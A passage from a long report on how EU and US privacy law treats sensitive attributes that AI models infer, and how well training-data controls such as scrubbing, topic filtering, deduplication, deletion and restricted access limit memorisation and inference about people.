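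The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that this definition includes opinions and assessments. A model's guess about a named person is therefore personal data.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data, and processing means nearly anything an organisation does with data, including collecting and storing it. The ban covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. The ten exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, and data the person has "manifestly made public". An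 organisation that relies on an exception also needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh.

Sex, age, income and education are not on the list. A company that guesses them from somebody's voice produces ordinary personal data.

### From a spouse's name to sexual orientation

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. One of these heads, identified as OT in the judgment, filed no declaration and went to court when the commission ruled that this broke the law. The Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether the names were special category data, given that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation without stating it.

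Article 9 covers data *revealing* ethnicity, politics or religion, but data *concerning* health, sex life or sexual orientation, and it was unclear whether "concerning" required a more direct link. In case C-184/20 (2022) the Court rejected that reading because it would protect some attributes better than others, whereas the GDPR is meant to give all of them a high level of protection. The Court held that data are sensitive if someone can work out a sensitive attribute from them by comparison or deduction. For example, someone who reads that a man's spouse is called Jonas can deduce the man's sexual orientation.

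By this reasoning, the name of almost anybody's spouse is sensitive data, because a husband's name reveals a woman's sexual orientation just as much as a wife's name would. Taken literally, the ruling means that a hotel needs an Article 9 exception to store a couple's booking.

### How strong does the clue have to be?

A spouse's name makes the inference nearly certain, but the Court has since applied the ban to weaker clues. *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned the data that Meta collects about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that a visit to a dating app, for example, can be special category data, whether or not the information it reveals is true and whether or not the company wanted it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under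 the ban. This creates a difficulty for anyone who trains a model on text from the web, where the two kinds of data are mixed.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the EU Court of Justice went further, holding that customers' Amazon orders for a German pharmacy's non-prescription medicines were health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought that the orders revealed too little about the customers' health, since people also buy medicine for relatives or to keep in the cupboard.

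None of these rulings sets a numerical threshold. In the earlier example of a forum's religious minority, ten independent habits would surely reveal religion in the Court's sense and one probably wouldn't, but a company can't tell from the case law where between one and ten the ban starts.

The exception for public data is narrow. In *Schrems* (C-446/21, 2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public event that he is gay. The Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, to personalise advertising. By the same logic, someone who writes "before Maghrib" on a public forum hasn't necessarily made their religion public.

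The main limit on the ban comes from an older case about Google Search, C-136/17 (2019). Since a search engine can't check every page it links to, the Court required its operator to comply only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means responding when someone asks it to remove a link. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, thinks this reasoning could help AI developers. Under its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for public consultation, developers who scrape special category data need an Article 9 exception. The Google ruling can be relevant to data they pick up only incidentally, provided they take measures to avoid collecting and spreading it.

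The Court was stricter with an online marketplace in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025). Somebody had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace must check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. It is unclear whether a developer with a web-sized training set is more like the search engine or the marketplace.

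### Can a trained model be personal data?

If a model itself counts as personal data, the GDPR applies to everyone who stores or shares it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, because it stores only statistical relations between fragments of words. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December.

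Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract data about the people in the training set and that queries could produce such data, even by accident. An authority has to consider every means that someone would be reasonably likely to use, and the opinion lists membership inference and attribute inference among the attacks that a model should resist. A good average result against these attacks would be weak evidence of anonymity, because a few people can still be highly exposed, as they were in the medical models that Knolle and colleagues attacked.

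This test protects only people whose data trained the model. A chatbot could pass it and still infer Marta's illness from her posts on the knitting forum. If it does, its answer is health data about her, and the GDPR applies to the organisation that asked for it. Her colleague may be exempt if he asked out of private curiosity, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activity, but an employer would not be exempt.

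### Sensitive data left in training sets

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, which would have undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that limit and proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special category data that remain in AI training sets or models.

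The exception isn't law as of December 2026. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they can't begin negotiating until the European Parliament has one too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees appeared in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but the political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

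The Council's changes mostly narrow the exception. Its June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains how it would work:

1. The exception covers only "incidental and residual" data, which the developer didn't intend to process and took steps to avoid, for example by filtering.
2. A developer who finds such data must erase it.
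3. If erasing it is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer must stop the model from using the data to infer outputs or disclosing it.
4. The developer must document the assessment and monitor whether the measures work.

The draft also excludes sensitive data that people give to a system after its release, and any case where the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose. The October text keeps the duties to delete or contain the data, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

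The exception fits memorisation much better than inference. A developer can delete a patient's record, but after C-184/20 a comment about a mall that was crowded before Maghrib may also be special category data, and no filter could find every such comment without removing a lot of ordinary conversation. Even deleting them all wouldn't stop the model from inferring religion, because it can learn the link between Maghrib and Islam from an encyclopaedia.

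The data protection authorities gave their joint opinion on 11 February, according to the Council of the EU. They objected most strongly to a different change, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The Council has dropped that change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The authorities seem to have objected less to the principle of the exception than to its vague scope. Conference slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a need for clarity about which incidental data the exception covers.

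In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March, Latvia objected to an exception for AI alone, arguing that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral and that such an exception could fragment the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting the exception, along with a separate article that lets developers rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI.

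That article drew the fiercest criticism after the October vote. In its statement *AI*, noyb (2026), the group Schrems founded, called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argued that AI companies' interests would now automatically prevail. Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring a company's interest to be weighed against those of the people affected, and the June draft kept that requirement explicitly. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German government objected mainly to provisions on trade secrets and cookies, so the votes are little evidence of disagreement over sensitive data.

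### What the AI Act bans and permits

The EU's AI Act regulates some kinds of inference directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and it exempts some police work.

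The ban leaves out health, sex, age and income, and it doesn't apply to inferences from text. A company would break it by using one of the HearSay models to sort callers by religion, but not by sorting them by income. A model isn't illegal merely because it can infer religion from a photograph. The Act treats systems that infer other protected attributes from biometric data as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. A 2026 reform postponed these duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

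The same reform changed a rule that permits the use of sensitive data. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, developers need to know people's ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary, and required them to delete the data afterwards. The Commission proposed to extend the permission to other AI systems and to require only that the processing be necessary, rather than strictly necessary.

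The use of special category data was among the main concerns in the authorities' January 2026 opinion, according to Mondaq. The law firm Legance (2026) reports that the compromise Parliament and the Council reached in May kept the strict test. Parliament passed the reform by 423 votes to 57, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, and the reform has been in force since July. The bias rule is now law, but the proposed exception for training data, which is separate from the reform, is not.

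### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the state laws that mention inferences define them in different ways:

| State | What its law covers |
|---|---|
| California | Personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes |
| Colorado | "Sensitive data inferences" are those that a company uses to indicate ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship |
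| Washington | Consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from other data, explicitly including by machine learning |
| Oregon | Personal data includes "derived data" that someone could link to a person |

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a company for their data are entitled to see its inferences about them, even if the company drew those inferences from public records. Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the company uses it to infer things about them. Colorado's rules normally require consent for sensitive inferences, and give the example of a company inferring someone's religion from location data that shows a visit to a mosque.

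Under these laws, whether data is sensitive mostly depends on what a company does with it, whereas the EU Court of Justice considers what somebody could deduce from it. If Washington's current law had applied to Target, the company's pregnancy predictions would have been health data, but its ordinary sales records would not. After *Lindenapotheke*, European judges might well treat the sales records as health data too.

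Enforcement has concentrated on companies that passed inferences on to others. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling characteristics, including medical decisions and religious views, that it had inferred from people's movements. The company accepted an order restricting its use of sensitive location data. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman the next month, supported much of the case but not the charge about sorting people by sensitive characteristics. In his view, federal law may require consent for collecting the data, but it doesn't restrict what a company infers from lawfully obtained data.

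In 2025 California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline. The state had accused it of giving advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. That inference doesn't require a sophisticated model. Both cases ended in agreements, so no court decided whether an inferred trait deserves the same protection as a disclosed one.

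### Is "sensitive" still a workable category?

Solove argued in October 2026 that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. First, most privacy laws rely on telling people what data a company collects and letting them agree or refuse. Target's customers knew that the shop recorded their soap and lotion purchases, but not that those purchases also revealed a pregnancy, so their consent to the record can't cover the inference. Second, if anyone can infer sensitive data from ordinary data, it becomes nearly impossible to decide which data count as sensitive. He cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes ranging from religion to social class.

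He says lawmakers face a problem whether or not they recognise inferences. If data count as sensitive whenever someone could deduce something sensitive from them, almost all data do, and a ban on processing them would be either ruinous or ignored. The European rulings illustrate this problem. If only explicit statements count, a company can avoid the rules by inferring what it would otherwise have to ask.

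*Data Is What Data Does* (2024) proposes regulating data according to use, harm and risk, instead of whether they are sensitive. Under that approach it wouldn't matter whether a shopping list is health data, only whether an insurer used it to refuse somebody cover. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) makes a more specific proposal for high-risk inferences. A company would have to justify in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge the result. A tool that is right 90% of the time should fail the reliability requirement if always guessing the most common answer would be right just as often.

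Rules about use are hard to enforce, though. The applicant who lost a job because of a guess about her religion probably doesn't know that anyone made the guess, so she can't complain, and the harm has happened by the time a regulator finds out. A ban on collecting or inferring the attribute applies earlier, and an inspector can enforce it by finding a column labelled "religion" in a database, without having to prove how the company used it. The category of sensitive data is hard to apply to borderline cases, but much of the abuse that people fear involves clear ones.

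Some defenders would therefore keep the category but narrow the test. Quinn and Malgieri (2021), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, favour a definition that depends mainly on the purpose of the processing, with context as a backstop. The stricter rules would then apply to a shop that analyses its sales records to identify pregnant customers, but not to one that keeps them for accounting. Colorado's rule on inferences works similarly. In Europe, a purpose test would require new legislation or a change of course by the Court, which held in *Meta Platforms* that intention doesn't matter.

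A law that banned inference itself would also have to exempt knowledge about whole populations. Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, make this argument about rules that decide when a company may release statistics or a trained model. Like Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, they count a release as relating to a person only if that person's data noticeably changed it, which exempts facts about smokers in general. They also require a sensible rule to permit some informative releases. A ban on every inference about anyone would permit none, since Dwork proved that no useful release meets Dalenius's goal.

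European guidance has not always made this exemption. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor listed inference among three risks that anonymisation must remove, and defined it as deducing the value of one attribute from others with significant probability. Read literally, that definition would stop a table linking smoking to lung cancer from counting as anonymous. The EDPB's test for AI models is closer to what Cohen and colleagues want, because it concerns people in the training data.

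The exemption covers releasing the pattern, but lawmakers can still restrict what others do with it. A hospital could publish a model that links drooping eyelids to myasthenia gravis without disclosing anything about Marta. An insurer that ran her forum posts through the model would create new data about her, and Article 9 would apply to the insurer even if the diagnosis were wrong.

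## What can controls on training data achieve?

Under the exception that EU lawmakers are debating, developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets and erase any they find later. Such controls mainly protect people whose data the developer leaves out, and do little for people whose posts the model first processes after training.

The table shows how the main controls apply to the three ways Marta's colleague might learn her diagnosis: pasting her forum posts into a chatbot, querying the hospital's length-of-stay model, and testing whether her watch log was in the sleep study.

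| Control | Inference from an input (forum posts) | Inference about a training record (hospital model) | Membership inference (sleep study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and identifiers | Very little effect | Makes it harder to link a record to a person | Very little effect |
| Leaving out sensitive records | Almost no effect | Protects the people left out | Protects the people left out |
| Filtering out a whole topic | Helps if the guess needs specialist knowledge | Protects people whose records go with the topic | Same |
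| Removing duplicates | Almost no effect | Reduces memorisation | Makes a record harder to detect |
| Collecting less | Almost no effect | Protects people never collected, but can expose others more | Same |
| Documenting sources | No direct effect | No direct effect | Can help the attacker |
| Deleting data on request | Almost no effect | Protects the person if the developer retrains | Same |
| Restricting access to the model | Little effect, since other models can make the same guess | Makes attacks harder | Makes attacks harder |

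### Removing names and identifiers

US health privacy rules let hospitals share patients' notes after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and birth dates. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the remaining text reveals. They ran a standard scrubbing program on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to predict facts about the patients from the scrubbed notes.

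The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the patient's borough, its AUC was 0.78 on scrubbed notes and 0.83 on the originals, so scrubbing removed only about a seventh of the model's advantage over chance. Even the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an invented patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader who doesn't know her birth date or postcode can still tell that she is a woman and probably lives in a wealthy area.

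Jiang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who predicts six such facts, finds the matching people in a complete list of patients and picks one at random. The best version of the attack named the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as an attacker who always guessed the most common values. They apply this rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and conclude that over 800,000 people are at risk. That doesn't follow, because the attack gets harder as the list gets longer. The six facts allow 5,760 combinations, so each combination matches an average of about 30 patients in the hospital's list but about 48,000 people in the urban population. A real attacker might have other clues, though, such as a patient's social media posts.

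Scrubbing probably helps more when a model has memorised its training notes, because it leaves an attacker who knows a patient's name and appointment details with much less to match. But Ronaghi and colleagues, who trained their model on unscrubbed notes, cite evidence that scrubbing programs work less well for some demographic groups, whose members would remain more exposed.

One control for photographs is to blur faces. CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, comes with a download program that blurs faces by default. Its curators found that models trained on the blurred images could still classify race and gender much better than chance. They suggested that the models used other cues, or that the program had missed some faces.

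*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) checked how many faces the blurring program had missed. In a random sample of 100,000 images, the program detected faces in about 25,000. A commercial detector then found human faces in 854 of the images where the program had detected none. These are only about 3% of the images with faces, but that rate implies at least 100 million such images in the whole collection. Most of the missed faces were tiny. A model trained on the collection could therefore have learned to infer sensitive attributes from the missed faces, or from the hair, clothes and surroundings that blurring leaves visible.

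### Filtering out people's records

A developer can instead drop a sensitive record. Hong and colleagues searched a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool images and found credit cards, passports and driving licences. In 142 cases, the text linked a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They estimate that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 résumés of people they could also find online, some of which mention a disability or the birth dates of the person's children. CommonPool's curators had filtered out pornographic and toxic material but had not looked for such documents, so these figures don't measure how well a filter for personal records would work.

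The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a website where people compare chatbots, filters its users' conversations for personal data before publishing them. A language model checks each conversation, and the site drops those that probably contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Dropping the whole conversation avoids the problem with scrubbed notes because no text remains. But the filter catches only what the model recognises as personal data, and it may miss a comment about eyelids that droop by dinner time.

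How much it protects people to leave their records out of the training data depends on what the attacker already knows. In the matched comparison by Ronaghi and colleagues, leaving out a patient's records removed most of what an attacker with the appointment details could learn, but made no difference when the attacker knew only public facts such as age and occupation.

### Filtering out a whole topic

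A more drastic option is to remove the knowledge that an inference depends on. The closest experiment tested models' medical knowledge, not whether they could infer a writer's illness. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier marked each medical token, and the models were not trained to predict those tokens. They still trained on the rest of each page.

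The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and were not noticeably worse at other subjects, including biology. On medical text, the largest one was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead of tokens, the largest model was as good as an unfiltered one trained with a 30th of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

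A model trained this way would probably not recognise myasthenia gravis in Marta's posts, because the link between her symptoms and the disease appears mostly in medical text. However, the filtered models' answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness. An attacker could also paste a description of the disease into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, combined filtering with other safeguards to help models resist attacks through the prompt.

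Filtering can't do the same for attributes such as sex, age, nationality or religion, because the clues to them are ordinary words. In the example of "boot" and "trunk", a developer could delete every sentence in which writers mention their nationality, but the model would still learn to separate British from American writers by their vocabulary. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove differences in vocabulary, hobbies, places and everything else that varies with an attribute.

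Deleting the statements might leave the model without a name for the group, but it could still learn from encyclopaedias and novels that British people say "boot". An attacker can also supply the names. Jiang and colleagues' model had seen only general text before they trained it on the notes, and 1,000 labelled examples were enough for it to beat chance on all six facts. A model can learn even from small remnants of a topic. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

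### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text much more easily than text that occurs once. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that memorised passages were often heavily duplicated, especially in the Enron emails and in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which models generated ten times as much memorised text when researchers left duplicates in the training data.

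In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition in training data affects whether personal facts can be recovered from a model. They inserted invented biographies, with details such as a birthplace, university and email address, into the training data between 0 and 256 times each. Once a biography had appeared 16 times, an attacker who knew the rest of it could recover a missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model almost every time, while an attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

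Programs that remove duplicate passages usually look for exact repeats, often of at least 50 tokens, so slightly edited copies can survive. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, trained a model on passages of 100 tokens, each repeated ten times, and ran a membership attack on them:

| Training data | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, with 4 tokens changed in each new copy | 0.87 |
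| Ten copies, with 32 tokens changed in each new copy | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile, a widely used training collection, also had a near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer. It estimates that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much memorisation as an exact copy. Near-copies are a particular problem in medical records, because doctors copy text from one note to the next and then edit it. In Ronaghi and colleagues' data, 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes.

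Rewording doesn't help much either. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies and could still extract the personal details. With many repetitions, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies. Removing duplicate text therefore does little to protect someone whose story appears in 50 differently worded news articles.

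### Limiting collection

The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Hong and colleagues argue that collecting billions of images "just in case" seems to break this rule. Collecting less protects the people whose data the developer never takes, but it can increase or reduce protection for everyone else.

Wei and colleagues found that models memorised the same inserted texts less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. A developer who cuts ordinary text but keeps the personal records would therefore make those records easier to extract. Adding personal data can also make existing records easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted. They extracted 57 addresses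 from a model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from one trained on all of them. Some addresses that were in both sets became up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. Together, the results suggest that developers should cut personal data first and keep the ordinary text.

Developers might also train on sensitive data early. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised them. But Borkar and colleagues found that a model can start to reproduce an address long after training on it, if later training data contain similar addresses. In their experiments, up to a third of the memorised addresses emerged this way.

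Website owners can try to limit collection by listing in a file called robots.txt what automated programs may not copy. CommonPool draws on copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to refuse AI developers. Its download program obeys refusals attached to individual images but not those in robots.txt. By April 2025, about 21% of the image links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the site had refused access. Anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could still use them.

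### Documenting sources

Documentation might let outsiders judge the risk, though it doesn't change what a model learns. CommonPool's documentation warns that it is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Its curators say it is for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. When Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded it and related collections about 2.2 million times. Companies usually reveal much less about their data. According to Du and colleagues, most leading language models come without any account of where their training data came from.

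Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, companies must give the rough amount of text, images and other data, and list the main public datasets and the web domains they copied most from. They must also state whether they used licensed data, data from their own users or synthetic data, and describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

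An outsider would learn very little from this summary about what a model can infer from an input. Almost any large collection of ordinary text teaches a model to guess a writer's sex or age, so testing the model is more informative. The summary is more relevant to people in the training data. Marta might learn from it that a developer copied text from her forum, but not whether her posts were included. The summary also doesn't have to include how often documents were repeated, how many times the model processed them or how much personal data the filters missed, though these facts largely determine how exposed she is.

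More detailed documentation would also help attackers. In the coin-flip experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the best realistic attack needed a second model trained on the same data, which an attacker can build only if the developer has published the data and the training recipe.

### Deletion requests

People can ask for their data to be removed only if they know a collection contains it. Someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a collection similar to CommonPool, asked for them to be removed, but one of LAION-5B's creators replied that the websites hosting the images were responsible. Even a curator who agrees can't delete other people's copies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes widely copied collections of tobacco companies' documents, which contain the Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees and job applicants. The documents became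 public through lawsuits in which these people took no part. The researchers distribute a version without the sensitive details, but the originals remain online.

Removing data from a trained model is harder. The most thorough method is to delete the records and train again. Borkar and colleagues sent a model 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training data every email address it reproduced, retrained it and sent the same prompts. The deleted addresses were gone, but the new model reproduced others. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. Retraining on unchanged data produced fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers think the original model had already nearly memorised the new addresses, since it predicted them unusually well.

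Developers who retrain a model to grant a deletion request should test whether the new model leaks other people's data. Retraining also doesn't stop inferences that depend on general patterns, as Jayaraman and Evans found with hospital data.

### Restricting access

Developers can also keep a model's internal workings private. The attacks in the coin-flip experiment need the probability that the model gives to each token, which a company offering a chatbot over the internet doesn't have to reveal. Keeping this private protects people in the training data better than people whose posts an attacker already has, because the attacker can use any other capable model to infer attributes from those posts. Developers can't withdraw a model's weights once they have published them, so the training data has to be safe before release.

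### Testing needs the data that developers try to avoid

Many of these experiments depended on sensitive labels. Jiang and colleagues needed to know each patient's sex and borough to check the model's guesses. A developer that doesn't record its users' religion can't measure how often its model guesses it correctly, or whether the model gives Muslims worse advice. Collecting this information creates the kind of record that privacy rules discourage, although EU law now permits it for some tests of bias.

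Researchers can ask volunteers for facts about themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with the people who had filmed the videos. Volunteers can agree to a particular use, and their answers are more reliable than a stranger's guesses. But people who fear exposure are probably the least likely to take part, and rare attributes require a very large group. Among 1,000 volunteers, about ten will have a condition that affects 1% of people. If the model identifies five of the ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%.

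A trusted organisation, such as a hospital or statistics office, could also hold the labels, run the test and give the developer only the totals. Ronaghi and colleagues kept all patient data inside a secure computing system. But to measure the disclosure of sensitive facts, they still had to extract those facts from the notes, so they had GPT-5 work out who had which diagnosis. An ethics board had waived the need for patients' consent. Outsiders also can't easily check such work. Jiang and colleagues published their code but can't release even the scrubbed notes, because people might identify the patients. Totals can also reveal a person's label if a developer has the test run twice, the second time with that person added, and compares the results.

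Synthetic data avoids exposing anyone. Wei and colleagues also knew exactly how often each invented biography had appeared in the training data, which they could never have known about real people. But synthetic data contains only the connections its makers put there. Wei and colleagues chose many of the biographical details at random, so the biographies test memorisation well but are of little use for testing inference from proxies.

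Wei and colleagues also inserted conversations by invented characters under random usernames. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models did little better than chance at picking the right character. Given a description and ten usernames, their best result was 34%, for conversations repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Real people's usernames and writing often contain clues about their age or background, so these results may understate what a model could infer about them.

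Publishing the results of an audit can create a similar problem. LAION-5B's creators offered a search tool that let people find their own pictures, but it also let anyone look for somebody else's. CommonPool records the position of every detected face so that the program can blur it, but users can just as easily use those positions to extract the faces. The researchers who cleaned the tobacco documents therefore decided not to publish where they had found the sensitive details. Outsiders can inspect the cleaned version but have no list of removals to check it against.
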